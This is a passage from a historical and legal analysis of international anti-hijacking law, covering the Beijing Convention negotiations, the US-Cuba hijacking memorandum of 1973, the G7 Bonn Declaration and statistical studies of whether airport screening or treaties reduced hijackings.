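The last group can include dual-use inputs, meaning goods with legitimate uses that can also be used in an attack. This worried freight carriers, because an airline seldom knows what a customer will do with a shipment. Italy's representative told ICAO's Council in October 2009 that industry and some states had strongly opposed the proposal, according to the minutes in ICAO's *Diplomatic Conference* (2010). The mental tests address much of the carriers' concern, because a carrier that knows nothing commits no offence. But they also make the offence hard to prove, and they do not require anyone to inspect or mark the cargo.

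Governments argued mostly about nuclear material. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-armed states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. An exemption in the draft would have protected shipments under the control of an NPT party if they were consistent with its obligations. India has nuclear weapons but has never joined the NPT, so its shipments would not have had the same protection. African states instead wanted to preserve their existing rights under the NPT.

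The compromise exempted transport that the NPT allows. It also let states outside the NPT move nuclear material under a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, even if the agreement covered only particular facilities. India still objected that the text discriminated against states outside the NPT. The complaint had some basis, because the exemption depends on NPT membership, but an offence defined without reference to the NPT would have criminalised officials for doing what the treaty permits.

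### Which law governs soldiers?

Piera and Gill (2021), in *Will the New ICAO-Beijing Instruments Build a Chinese Wall*, describe the negotiations in detail and call the clause on armed forces the most controversial issue. The older treaties excluded military aircraft but did not mention attacks by soldiers on civil aircraft. The Beijing treaties exclude the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict, where international humanitarian law (the law of war) governs them. They also exclude the official duties of a state's military forces at other times, to the extent that other rules of international law apply. Under a further paragraph, these exclusions do not make unlawful acts lawful or prevent prosecution under other laws.

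If soldiers bomb a civil airliner during a war, a country that finds them has no duty under the Beijing Convention to extradite or prosecute them. Van der Toorn points out that states could still prosecute the bombing if it was a war crime. Supporters of the clause argued that it changed nothing. Similar wording already appeared in UN conventions on terrorist bombings and nuclear terrorism, and in their view states had always understood the aviation treaties not to apply to military activity.

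The Middle East group wanted the aviation treaties and the law of war to apply together. Other critics objected most to applying the exclusion in peacetime. Some thought the exclusion should require a formal declaration of war, because otherwise an aggressor might escape accountability. Piera and Gill doubt that the clause merely restates existing law, because some earlier ICAO Council decisions and some state practice do not fit that view. They also list cases the clause leaves unclear, such as the seizure of an airliner by secret service agents and NATO's bombing of Libyan airports in 2011. The critics' case is stronger for peacetime than for war, because the law of war provides a developed set of crimes, while the phrase "other rules of international law" does not identify which rules would apply in peacetime.

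Negotiators barely changed the wording from the first draft to the last. Canada had warned the Council in 2009 that it might be too early for a conference, noting that the same issue was holding up a general terrorism convention at the UN. France, Britain and Argentina replied that only a conference could settle such a political question. The conference's chairman eventually proposed a package that included both the transport offence and the military clause. The Middle East group, India and Pakistan opposed it, and the conference had to vote. The convention passed by 55 votes to 14 and the protocol by 57 to 13, whereas the Hague Convention had passed forty years earlier with no votes against.

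### Why Beijing took so much longer

The Montreal Convention was in force less than three years after the bombings that prompted it. The Beijing Convention took almost seventeen.

| Treaty | Attack to signature | Signature to entry into force | Ratifications needed | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Convention | 1 year 7 months | 1 year 4 months | 10 | 189 (May 2024) |
| Airports protocol | 2 years 2 months | 1 year 5 months | 10 | 177 (May 2024) |
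| Beijing Protocol | 9 years | 7 years 4 months | 22 | 60 (July 2026) |
| Beijing Convention | 9 years | 7 years 10 months | 22 | 60 (July 2026) |

ICAO spent part of the nine years before signature revising a 1952 treaty on damage that aircraft cause on the ground, and the meetings that produced the Beijing texts began only in 2007. The existing treaties probably also made new ones less urgent. In 1970 no aviation treaty dealt properly with a bomb planted from the ground, but by 2001 almost every government had joined treaties against hijacking and sabotage.

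The higher threshold explains only part of the delay between signature and entry into force. Saint Lucia was the first to ratify, in September 2012, and Switzerland was the tenth, in December 2014, according to *Convention on the Suppression of Unlawful Acts Relating to International Civil Aviation* in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. Even with the Montreal Convention's threshold of ten ratifications, the Beijing Convention would have taken more than four years to enter into force.

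The quarrels in Beijing may have discouraged some governments, but other recent ICAO treaties have also been slow to take effect. The 2014 protocol on disruptive passengers took almost six years, even though it has no clause on nuclear cargo. Two 2009 conventions on compensation for damage on the ground each needed 35 ratifications, and by May 2024 they had 12 and 10. At the Council meeting in 2009, Russia and Venezuela pointed out that few states had signed those conventions and worried that the same would happen with the Beijing texts.

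Attacks had also become less frequent. Piera and Gill report that ICAO recorded an average of twenty incidents a year from 2007 to 2010, then five in 2011 and nine in 2012. The decline may have slowed ratification of the new treaties, just as the wave of hijackings seems to have sped up ratification of the Tokyo Convention. But the new treaties' content was also more disputed, and we can't tell from the dates how much each factor mattered.

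### Who remains outside

ICAO's *Status of Certain States with Regard to Selected International Air Law Instruments* (2026) lists 56 parties to the Beijing Convention and 57 to the Beijing Protocol as of February 2026. Both totals had reached 60 by July, after further accessions and ratifications recorded in ICAO's *Chronological List of Ratifications and Other Depositary Activities* (2026). China, Russia, France, Germany, Turkey, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have joined the convention.

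The United States, Britain, Spain, Brazil, South Korea, Indonesia and Mexico signed the convention on the day it was adopted but have not ratified it. Australia signed in 2013 and has not ratified it either, although it proposed the transport offence. India, Japan, Canada and Italy are not on the Dutch list. Opposition in 2010 is therefore a poor guide to membership today. It may explain India's absence, but several Gulf states have joined despite the Middle East group's opposition.

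Some members have limited what they accept. Russia limits the last group of cargo to goods covered by its international agreements and export-control lists, which makes a vague category more definite. Singapore reads the military clause as also covering civilians who direct official military activities. Turkey and Saudi Arabia declared that joining does not oblige them to deal with countries with which they have no diplomatic relations. Cyprus called Turkey's declaration invalid because it would prevent the cooperation the convention is meant to create.

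When a state that has joined the Beijing Convention seeks a suspect from one that has not, the 1971 Montreal Convention still applies if both are parties to it. That convention does not stop the second state from refusing extradition on the ground that the crime was political.

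## What could be done about states that sheltered hijackers?

The Hague Convention had no sanctions for a party that ignored its duties, and Cuba, the destination of most hijackers of American aircraft, did not join until after the September 2001 attacks. Porat quotes President Osvaldo Dorticós as saying that ratification would not prevent hijackings because they stemmed from the Vietnam War and the killing of Black Americans. A Cuban delegate gave ICAO a more practical reason in 1970, saying that only bilateral agreements based on equality and reciprocity could stop hijacking.

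Governments used both negotiation and threats to deal with countries that sheltered hijackers. In 1973 the United States and Cuba, which had no diplomatic relations, negotiated an agreement in which each promised to return hijackers or put them on trial. In 1978 seven large industrial democracies threatened to cut off flights to any country that did neither.

### How Washington and Havana changed places

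Cuba kept seeking talks after Washington refused its August 1961 offer to exchange hijackers. Each government suspected the other of organising the hijackings. On 17 August, Ernesto "Che" Guevara met Kennedy's aide Richard Goodwin in a suburb of Montevideo. Guevara, who was leading Cuba's delegation at a regional conference, told Goodwin that Cuba was not behind the hijackings. He also suggested that talks on hijacking could serve as cover for talks on the two countries' wider quarrels, which he said the American public would not accept if held openly. The Americans declined.

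In December 1968 the United States proposed to Cuba, through the Swiss embassy that represented American interests in Havana, that each country return people who hijacked commercial aircraft. The national security adviser, Kissinger (1969), in *Memorandum from the President’s Assistant For National Security Affairs*, warned President Nixon that the United States' earlier refusal of "essentially the same proposal" might prove embarrassing. Secretary of State William Rogers, whose report Kissinger attached, counted 17 American aircraft hijacked in 1968, compared with seven from 1961 to 1967. Rogers also passed on advice that there were "very limited possibilities" of stopping hijackers before they boarded, which helps explain why American diplomats worked so hard to get them back.

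Cuba replied on 1 February 1969 that it could not make a bilateral commitment "under present circumstances", but that it might take measures of its own if hijackings continued at the same rate. It also agreed to let limited numbers of Cubans return home legally, which might remove one motive for hijacking, and to let passengers fly back on the hijacked aircraft instead of waiting for another. Fidel Castro told the Swiss ambassador that he was worried too, especially since most hijackers were "not completely normal people".

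That September, the Cuban government adopted Law 1226, which allowed it to return a hijacker to any state that asked for him, on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Cuba kept the right to give asylum to people who had hijacked an aircraft or ship for political reasons to escape "a real danger of death or grave repression". But the law also covered other offences, including leaving Cuba without permission, and Cuba wanted the United States to accept all of them.

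In June 1970 Kissinger sent Nixon a narrower draft, which Nixon approved. Each country would return hijackers on request, but could keep its own nationals and anyone it granted asylum. These terms applied equally to both countries but were likely to favor the United States. Most hijackers who reached Cuba were American citizens, so Cuba would have had to return them unless it gave them asylum. Rogers expected most hijackers arriving from Cuba to qualify for asylum in the United States. Castro had already said that any government wanting an agreement must accept the Cuban law "article by article without removing a single comma".

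Foreign Minister Raúl Roa repeated that condition in September 1970. The Swiss ambassador repeatedly asked him what Cuba wanted to change in the American draft, got no clear answer, and concluded that Cuba was stalling. *Memorandum from Arnold Nachmanoff of the National Security Council Staff* recommended sending another note that December to keep Cuba under pressure, though Nachmanoff saw no sign that Cuba was more willing to reach an agreement.

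The main obstacle was the offence of leaving Cuba. At a closed Senate hearing in July 1971, American officials said they could not treat it as a crime because people have a recognised right to leave a country. Feldman's *Memorandum from the Assistant Legal Adviser for Inter-American Affairs* records that no senator asked why an exception for asylum would not solve the problem. The question would have been reasonable, since both the Cuban law and the American draft had such an exception. Senator William Fulbright suggested that the Hague Convention would be meaningless without Cuba. Feldman replied that hijackers were increasingly taking American aircraft to other countries, and that an international consensus might eventually influence Cuba.

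### The Southern Airways hijacking

On 10 November 1972, three fugitives seized a Southern Airways DC-9 with 31 passengers and crew after it left Birmingham, Alabama. When the airline paid only $2 million of the ransom they wanted, they threatened to crash the plane into the Oak Ridge nuclear facility. They also shot and wounded the co-pilot and several passengers before flying to Havana. The Cuban authorities promptly arrested them and, Porat writes, returned the ransom to the airline.

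These men had no plausible claim to asylum, and they had nearly caused a catastrophe. According to Porat, both governments now feared a disaster that would damage their reputations. Cuba had other reasons to act. It had largely given up promoting armed revolution and was trying to repair relations with Latin American governments, but hijackers were bringing those countries' aircraft to Havana too. Cuba was also attracting violent criminals who had no interest in its politics and chose it because it would not extradite them.

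Within days Radio Havana announced that Cuba was ready to take steps towards a broad agreement. Rogers asked the Swiss ambassador in Washington, Felix Schnyder, to send a reply. Hurwitch's *Memorandum of Conversation between Secretary Rogers and Swiss Ambassador Schnyder* records that Rogers accepted Castro's wish to negotiate through the Swiss and stressed that American policy towards Cuba was otherwise unchanged. The United States also broke with its practice since the 1940s by ordering the extradition of three hijackers who had arrived about ten days after the Southern Airways incident. One official complained that "the price is too great" when the United States considered deporting three Cubans who had forced a vessel to land at Key West.

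Cuban and Swiss officials first met in Havana on 25 November, and the Cubans brought a draft. Less than three months later, Cuba and the United States agreed on a text. Earlier talks had failed because Cuba wanted the United States to return illegal exiles, including those already there, and to stop émigré groups from attacking Cuba, according to *Memorandum From Serban Vallimarescu of the National Security Council Staff* (Vallimarescu, 1973). In the final text, Cuba dropped its demand for the return of people who had already arrived, and in exchange the United States promised to prosecute anyone in its territory who prepared such attacks in future.

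### What the memorandum required

The memorandum of understanding between the United States and Cuba took effect on 15 February 1973, the day they exchanged notes, with no wait for ratifications. Switzerland represented the United States in Havana, and Czechoslovakia represented Cuba in Washington. The full text is in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Exchange of notes constituting an agreement relating to hijacking of aircraft* (1974).

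Suppose a man hijacks an American airliner to Havana and collects a ransom on the way. Under the first article, Cuba has to return him to the United States for trial or try him in its own courts, on the charge that carries the most severe penalty the circumstances allow. If Cuban law does not punish what he did, Cuba has to return him unless the offence is minor. It must also protect the passengers, crew and aircraft, help them continue their journey without delay, and send the ransom back with them. The United States has the same duties towards Cuba, and the article covers ships and boats as well as aircraft.

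The memorandum required a trial, which was stricter than the Hague Convention's duty to submit the case to prosecutors. Each country could also try its own citizens at home instead of handing them over, which met the concern behind the exception for nationals in the American draft of 1970.

Two other articles dealt with Cuban grievances. Each government had to try people who organised or joined expeditions from its territory to attack the other country, or aircraft and vessels travelling to or from it. Each also had to apply its immigration, health and customs laws strictly to nationals of the other country who arrived illegally.

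The exception was narrow. It covered hijackers who were wanted for strictly political reasons, were in "real and imminent danger of death" and had no other viable way to leave. It did not apply if they had extorted money or injured anyone. A Cuban who hijacked a boat to Florida only because he hated the government would not have qualified, and neither would a condemned dissident who wounded a pilot. Even when a hijacker met every condition, the article only allowed the receiving government to take mitigating circumstances into account. Vallimarescu told the White House that this left asylum possible, but the article does not mention asylum or expressly release the government from its duty to return or try the person.

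The agreement was to last five years, and the two governments could renew it for another five by express decision. Either could end it earlier with six months' written notice. Porat credits the agreement, the few extraditions that followed and stricter airport security with ending the wave of hijackings. The agreement and the new security measures came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

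### Stolen boats and a bombed airliner

The two governments soon disagreed about what they had promised. In August 1976 Cuba complained about four cases in which Cubans had stolen boats to reach the United States. It warned that it might treat a failure to punish those responsible as an American withdrawal from the agreement. The State Department replied in its *Message From the Department of State to the Swiss Embassy in Havana* that two of the boats had never reached American waters and that it presumed them lost at sea. It offered to return the other two, both small dinghies, but refused to act against the people who had taken them, noting that there was no evidence of firearms or threats.

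Cuba had a reasonable case on the wording. The first article applies to anyone who takes a vessel from one country to the other, with or without force. But the American government had told the Senate in 1971 that it would never treat leaving Cuba as a crime, and punishing people who had escaped in dinghies would have come close to that. The negotiators had not really settled their old disagreement about refugees.

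On 6 October 1976 a bomb destroyed Cubana Flight 455 off Barbados and killed all 73 people on board. In a speech on 15 October, Castro accused American government agencies of involvement and gave formal notice that Cuba was withdrawing from the memorandum. If the accusation was true, the United States had violated the duty that mattered most to Cuba, which was to prosecute people who planned attacks from American soil. In a second message that autumn, the State Department categorically denied any American role in the bombing and called the withdrawal "unjustified and arbitrary". It said it would hold Cuba strictly accountable for any encouragement the decision gave to hijackers. Under the six-month rule, the agreement remained in force until 15 April 1977.

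After that, the memorandum no longer required Cuba to return or try hijackers from the United States, and Cuba was still outside the Hague Convention. Some cooperation survived. Porat notes that Cuba extradited the Southern Airways hijackers to the United States years after their arrest. The return of aircraft and passengers had never depended on the memorandum, and Rogers had called Cuba "meticulous" about it in 1969. But this was a policy that Cuba could vary. When hijackers brought a Costa Rican airliner to Cuba in October 1970, Castro was angry with Costa Rica's president, and the Cubans kept the aircraft longer than usual and overcharged for repairs.

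### Why the Rome conference failed

While bargaining with Cuba, the United States also tried to get other governments to agree on penalties for states that sheltered hijackers. An ICAO meeting in late 1972 voted 17 to 1 to call a conference on the subject, with Egypt against and eight members abstaining, including France and the Soviet Union. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in *U.S. Hails ICAO for Adopting Proposal to Combat Skyjacking* that the Americans hoped for a treaty under which states would suspend air services to an offending country. A secondary boycott was also possible.

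Such a boycott would be weak if only some countries joined it, because other airlines could take over the abandoned routes. That October, the British minister Joseph Godber similarly told the House of Commons that the essence of success lay in "collective application by the international community" (Hansard, 1972).

In January 1973, ICAO's Legal Committee could not agree on a boycott treaty. ICAO recorded that the committee instead voted 38 to 8, with 11 abstentions, to forward four proposals. JTA's *ICAO Fails to Adopt Measure Against International Skyjacking* describes one of them, a Nordic plan for a separate convention under which investigators would establish the facts when a state violated the Tokyo, Hague or Montreal Convention. A State Department spokesman said the United States was "modestly but only modestly satisfied".

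An extraordinary session of ICAO's Assembly and a diplomatic conference opened together in Rome on 28 August. Eighteen days earlier, Israel had intercepted a Lebanese airliner because it believed terrorist leaders were on board, and Arab governments wanted ICAO to punish Israel. JTA's *Israel Moves to Block Sanction Efforts by Arabs at ICAO Parley* reports that Israel responded by listing 11 attacks from 1968 to 1972 and said ICAO had not acted against the offenders in any of them. According to JTA's *Israeli Delegate to ICAO Hooted and Jeered by Arab Delegates*, Arab delegates interrupted Israel's delegate so loudly that the chairman called a coffee break. Delegates then voted to condemn Israel.

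Britain and Switzerland proposed denying overflight rights to the airlines of states that did not comply with the Hague and Montreal Conventions. Opponents replied that only the UN Security Council could authorise collective sanctions, and the proposal failed. The meetings ended on 21 September without agreement to amend the Chicago Convention or adopt a new treaty. Governments passed only ICAO's *Resolution Concerning Unlawful Interference With Civil Aviation* (1973).

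The quarrel over the Lebanese airliner made agreement harder, but it was probably not the main cause of the failure, because the Legal Committee had failed to agree on a boycott seven months earlier. Many governments were willing to promise to prosecute hijackers but did not want other states to judge whether they had kept that promise.

### The Bonn Declaration

The next serious attempt came from the G7 (the United States, Japan, West Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada), a group small enough to act without a vote in ICAO. Its leaders met in Bonn in July 1978 for an economic summit. Nine months earlier, Palestinian hijackers allied with West Germany's Red Army Faction had taken a Lufthansa aircraft to Mogadishu, where German commandos freed the hostages.

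Blumenau (2016), in *The Group of 7 and International Terrorism*, traces the idea for a declaration to the Japanese prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, rather than to the Germans. Fukuda's government had drawn criticism for giving in to hijackers from the Japanese Red Army. German and American officials had not mentioned terrorism in their preparations for the summit. The leaders discussed the wording over lunch on the last day.

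Under the G7's *Statement on Air-Hijacking* (1978), if a country refused to extradite or prosecute hijackers, or did not return the aircraft, the seven governments would "take immediate action to cease all flights to that country". They would also begin action to halt all incoming flights from there, and flights by that country's airlines from anywhere else. The seven countries then accounted for about 70 per cent of airline passengers in the non-communist world, so this was potentially a severe penalty, and they hoped the threat alone would be enough to make countries comply.

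President Jimmy Carter later wrote that the main target was Libya, and that its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, stopped supporting hijackers immediately after letters from the seven. Blumenau searched German, British and American archives and found no evidence for either claim.

The Bonn declaration was a political commitment, not a treaty, and it left much unclear. *Questions Arising Out of the Bonn Statement on Air Hijacking* (1978), a paper by Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office, lists some of the unanswered questions, including whether the declaration applied to a country that only refuelled a hijacked aircraft, whether governments would act separately or together, and what would happen if a country prosecuted a hijacker but gave him "an absurdly small sentence". The Hague Convention had also left that last question open.

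A more serious difficulty was that the seven had promised to let other countries' airlines fly to their territory. France argued that the seven would have to amend their bilateral air agreements before stopping the flights, and it feared that its own airline would lose business. The other six thought the legal problem less serious, but West German officials calculated that full implementation would mean changing 80 treaties, with parliamentary approval for each, and would take at least eight years. Experts from the seven countries agreed on points of contact and consultation during a hijacking, but their last meeting, in May 1979, ended without a mechanism for imposing the sanctions.

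West Germany's foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, had predicted a "snowball effect" as other countries joined. By May 1979 only fourteen had publicly done so, among them Australia, Portugal and the Philippines. The Netherlands and other smaller European countries resented being asked to adopt a policy they had not helped write. Algerian officials politely told the German ambassador that the matter belonged at the UN, where governments could consider how it affected national liberation movements.

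The G7's *Press Release on Airhijacking* (1979), issued at the next summit in Tokyo, described this more favourably. It said that the seven countries had agreed on procedures for prompt implementation and had not needed to use them. Blumenau confirms that the countries involved in hijackings since Bonn had tried or extradited the hijackers, but doubts that they did so because of the declaration. There had been few serious hijackings that year, so the declaration had not been tested much.

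### Afghanistan and South Africa

In March 1981 hijackers took a Pakistan International Airlines aircraft to Afghanistan, where the Soviet-backed government of Babrak Karmal gave them refuge. At their Ottawa summit that July, the G7 leaders accused Afghanistan of a "flagrant breach" of the Hague Convention and proposed to suspend all flights to and from the country unless it took immediate steps to comply (Reagan Library, 1981). They also said that certain other states had failed to deal properly with several hijackings, but did not name or threaten them.

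The Karmal government did not extradite or prosecute the hijackers. Ariana Afghan Airlines flew to only three of the seven countries: Britain, France and West Germany. Hansard's *International Terrorism* records that these three decided, with the agreement of the others, to end their air services agreements or arrangements with Afghanistan. This was slower than the immediate halt promised in Bonn, because such agreements normally stay in force for a notice period. It also largely avoided the French objection, since ending an agreement under its own terms does not break it.

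Levitt, in *International Counterterrorism Cooperation*, calls the sanctions against Ariana the most important action the seven took to carry out their declarations. Blumenau is less impressed, because Afghanistan accounted for a tiny share of Western airlines' business and penalising it was a convenient way to embarrass Moscow. Both judgements can be right, since the seven imposed a real penalty on a government that had broken the convention, but the case shows little about what they would have done to a valuable trading partner.

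South Africa came closer to being such a test. In late 1981 mercenaries fled a failed coup in the Seychelles by hijacking an Air India aircraft to South Africa, which at first released 33 of them. Blumenau writes that the United States and the Seychelles threatened to invoke the Bonn Declaration, and that South Africa put the hijackers on trial to avoid diplomatic embarrassment. Five men were facing charges by 2 December. A week later a British member of Parliament asked whether the government would cancel its air agreements with South Africa. The minister Douglas Hurd replied that the question did not arise, because the investigation was continuing and prosecutors could still bring more charges (Hansard, 1981). Britain was evidently willing, at least for the time being, to accept a limited prosecution as enough to avoid sanctions.

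After that, the seven could not agree to go much further. An American memorandum at the Reagan Library, apparently from 1985, contains a complaint that France was blocking joint action against terrorism beyond the Bonn Declaration.

### Punishing states for treaties they had not joined

The Bonn text covered any country that refused to extradite or prosecute a hijacker, whether or not it had joined the Hague Convention. On its face, it applied to Cuba, which had rejected the convention and withdrawn from the memorandum. A country outside the convention could object that the seven were punishing it for breaking a rule it had never accepted.

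One reply is that a government can refuse scheduled flights by foreign airlines if it has not agreed to admit them, even when the other country has broken no law. This reply is persuasive, but it does not apply when an air services agreement is in force. To suspend flights under such an agreement without notice, a government needs a legal justification, such as an earlier violation by the other country. A state that had not joined the Hague Convention would not have violated it by sheltering a hijacker.

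The British government avoided the problem by reading the declaration narrowly. In another answer in December 1981, also in Hansard (1981), Hurd began with the duty in Article 7 of the Hague Convention and described the flight ban as a response to countries that failed to fulfil "these international obligations". West German officials had likewise said that the aim was to make states respect commitments they had already made. Afghanistan fitted this reading because it was a party to the convention. G7 officials also took the absence of objections to the threatened boycott as a sign that such sanctions were generally acceptable. That is weak evidence, since the G7 had not yet imposed any sanctions under the declaration, and Tanzania and Nigeria had openly opposed the declaration as a whole.

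The narrow reading made the sanctions easier to defend but limited their use. In April 1986 a member of Parliament asked for a ban on flights to Libya and Syria for as long as they continued their terrorist activities. The foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, replied that Britain considered suspending air services only for states that failed to observe the conventions on hijacking (Hansard, 1986). A government could therefore support terrorists in other ways without risking its air links under the Bonn Declaration. When the Security Council cut off flights to Libya in 1992, it relied on its own power to bind all UN members, which opponents of the British and Swiss proposal had insisted on in Rome.

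## Did the treaties reduce hijacking, or did airport screening?

Hijackings of American airliners nearly stopped in 1973. *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (Landes, 1978) counted 124 hijackings and attempts from 1968 to 1972, one in 1973, and ten more by the third quarter of 1976. Hijackings elsewhere also fell, from 174 in the first five years to 56 between 1973 and the third quarter of 1976. The yearly rate fell by almost 90 per cent for American airliners and by more than half elsewhere.

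By early 1973 the Hague Convention had been in force for over a year, American airlines had started searching every passenger, and Cuba had promised to return or try hijackers. Most of the economists and criminologists who have studied the decline in hijackings credit the searches. They have good evidence that something done in early 1973 reduced hijackings of American flights, but weaker evidence about which measure it was. None of them directly tested whether joining the Hague Convention affected the number of hijackings.

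### From profiles to universal screening

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, convened an anti-hijacking task force in February 1969. Koerner (2013) writes in *The Skies Belong to Us* that the airlines had enough political influence to block any measure that might inconvenience their customers, so the task force needed one that most travellers would not notice. Its psychologist, John Dailey, studied more than seventy American hijackings and listed the hijackers' characteristics. Airlines then began checking passengers for weapons if they fitted a behavioural profile.

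On 11 September 1970, during the Dawson's Field crisis, President Nixon ordered airlines to use surveillance equipment at all appropriate airports. Armed marshals, about 1,200 at their peak, began flying on selected routes that autumn. According to the National Academies, the FAA issued a rule on 1 February 1972 that required airlines to screen all passengers by at least one of several methods. Comparing passengers with the profile was enough to comply.

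There were 35 hijacking attempts in 1972. Universal screening began on 5 January 1973, when airlines had to start checking every passenger and all carry-on luggage for weapons before every flight. A month later, the FAA also required a local police officer at each checkpoint. Kaufer (1974), in *The Security Fixation*, called the screening order sweeping and unprecedented but noted that it had still caused little controversy after 21 months.

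### Two measures, 41 days apart

The memorandum between the United States and Cuba took effect on 15 February 1973, 41 days after universal screening began. Researchers who count hijackings by quarter therefore see both measures start in the same quarter. Using the exact dates helps little, because at the 1972 rate about four hijacking attempts would have occurred between them, too few to measure the effect of screening alone.

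Landes found that 96 per cent of hijackers in 1969 were trying to reach Cuba, but only 25 per cent in 1972. The memorandum, in which Cuba promised to return hijackers, should have made little difference to the other 75 per cent, so it can't explain most of the fall in hijackings.

Some of those other hijackers demanded ransom and a parachute, and this kind of hijacking might have ended even without universal screening. In November 1971 a man using the name D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in ransom, and no one has found him. Seventeen later hijackers made the same demands, and all of them failed. A change to the rear doors of the aircraft they used also made jumping much more dangerous. Landes thought that by the end of 1972 the odds were bad enough to discourage further attempts.

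### What Landes estimated

Landes assumed that potential hijackers weigh what they hope to gain against their chances of arrest, prison and a long sentence. He related these risks to the number of hijackings per quarter using regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other factors constant. He also analysed the number of days and flights between one hijacking and the next, because about half the quarters had no hijackings.

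He then took the relationships he had found up to the end of 1972 and forecast what would have happened without universal screening, if the chance of arrest had stayed at its 1972 level. The forecasts gave 41 to 60 more hijackings by late 1976 than the 11 that occurred. (His conclusion puts the upper figure at 67.)

Landes attributed about 55 per cent of this reduction to the screening itself, which could catch hijackers before they boarded, and the rest to a higher chance of arrest once a hijacking had begun. The memorandum raised that chance, but so did screening, because it gave crews less reason to believe a hijacker who claimed to have a weapon. If a quarter of hijackers would still have headed for Cuba, the memorandum could account for only about a quarter of the remaining 45 per cent, or roughly a tenth of the whole reduction.

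He also tested whether hijacking was a worldwide fad that ran its course, using hijackings abroad as a measure of the fad's strength. He estimated that halving foreign hijackings from 1968 to 1972 would have meant 19 to 23 fewer in the United States, while raising the American arrest rate from 45 to 80 per cent would have meant 68 to 78 fewer. American arrest rates had no significant relationship with hijackings abroad, as one would expect if they were deterring potential hijackers of American aircraft.

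Landes was less certain that screening was worth the money. It added about $194 million to security costs between 1973 and 1976, or between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking it deterred, depending on how much of the deterrence is credited to the memorandum. To justify that spending, the harm to each hijacked passenger would have to be equivalent to a loss of $76,718 to $219,221. The calculation leaves out the time passengers spent in queues.

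Landes's findings on punishment are less secure than his findings on arrest. He concluded that longer sentences reduced hijackings, but Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, examined the version of his analysis that accounts for foreign hijackings and found no statistically discernible effect of harsher punishment.

### Before and after

Most later researchers used interrupted time series analysis. Suppose a country has ten hijackings a quarter before a new rule and four a quarter afterwards. The rule may not explain the whole drop, because hijackings may already have been falling, and quarters with many hijackings often follow each other. The researcher first models these patterns, then estimates how far the later counts differ from what the patterns predict. The method can show that something changed at a particular date, but it cannot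 distinguish between two causes that began at the same time.

*Intervention Policy Analysis of Skyjackings and Other Terrorist Incidents* (Cauley and Im, 1988) uses monthly counts from 1968 to 1979 to examine the 1973 screening rules, better embassy security from 1976 and a 1977 UN convention protecting diplomats. Monthly data are finer than Landes's quarterly data, but screening and the memorandum began in neighbouring months, so their effects are still hard to separate.

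Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, used data from 1968 to 1988 to compare screening with international agreements. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings, while the agreements had no discernible effect on terrorism. They suggested that governments have incentives to break their promises to cooperate. In a companion paper, Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) judged metal detectors the most successful of four American policies.

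This is the strongest statistical evidence against the treaties, but the test was crude. According to Lum and colleagues, the anti-hijacking measures it covered were UN resolutions from 1969 and 1970. The Hague Convention did not take effect until October 1971, and states joined it one by one over many years. A test for a change at a single date could easily miss a gradual effect. The result does show that a declaration by governments was not enough to stop hijackers.

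### Hijackers with different motives

Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, assembled a list of 1,101 attempts worldwide from 1931 to 2003 and analysed 826 of them, up to 1985. They used a hazard model, which estimates how soon the next event will come. If 20 days have passed since the last hijacking attempt, the hazard is the chance of another on day 21. In simplified form, their model is:

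hazard = baseline × exp(*b*₁ × policies + *b*₂ × motive + *b*₃ × circumstances)

The baseline hazard depends on how many days have passed. Each policy counts as 0 before it starts and 1 afterwards, and a policy with coefficient *b* multiplies the hazard by exp(*b*). For flights from American airports, the measures of early 1973 had a coefficient of −1.598. Since exp(−1.598) is about 0.20, the hazard on any given day was about 80 per cent lower than it would have been without them. The table converts the other coefficients in the same way.

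| Type of attempt | Number | After Cuba's law, October 1970 | After the U.S. screening rule of early 1972 | After the measures of early 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From U.S. airports | 265 | −39% | +99% | −80% |
| From other airports | 556 | no clear effect | −40% | −48% |
| Diverted to Cuba | 272 | −34% | no clear effect | −62% |
| Terrorist | 123 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
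| Not terrorist | 700 | no clear effect | no clear effect | −63% |

The last column combines universal screening, the police officers at checkpoints and the memorandum because Dugan and colleagues could not separate their effects. The effect disappeared when they tried later starting dates, so the change seems to date from early 1973.

The results for 1972 show why a change in hijacking after a new policy may not be an effect of that policy. The rule applied only to American airports, yet the hazard of hijacking rose there and fell abroad. Dugan and colleagues suggest that hijackers may not have noticed the new checks, whereas metal detectors were easy to notice. That could explain why the rule failed in the United States, but not why the hazard fell abroad.

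The second important result concerns Cuba's decision to make hijacking a crime. Attempts to reach Cuba became less frequent after October 1970, while hijacking attempts from other airports did not clearly change, as one would expect if the law worked. The date is doubtful, however, because Cuba had already adopted Law 1226, on returning hijackers, in September 1969. Late October 1970 also came soon after Nixon's security order and about six weeks before states signed the Hague Convention. Another explanation, from Landes, is that some hijackers had come home voluntarily and Americans were learning how Cuba treated them.

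Dugan and colleagues conclude that the policies deterred ordinary hijackers but not terrorists, though their data support this only weakly. They estimated that terrorist attempts fell by 47 per cent after early 1973, but with just 123 cases the estimate was too uncertain to show a clear effect. It was also not significantly different from the 63 per cent fall among other hijackers. Terrorists may have been harder to deter, but the study does not establish that screening had no effect on them.

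### Other kinds of attack

A group that can no longer get weapons onto an aircraft might attack something else. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* quotes the economist Walter Enders, who compares terrorist groups to businesses and says they switch to a similar type of attack when one becomes harder to carry out.

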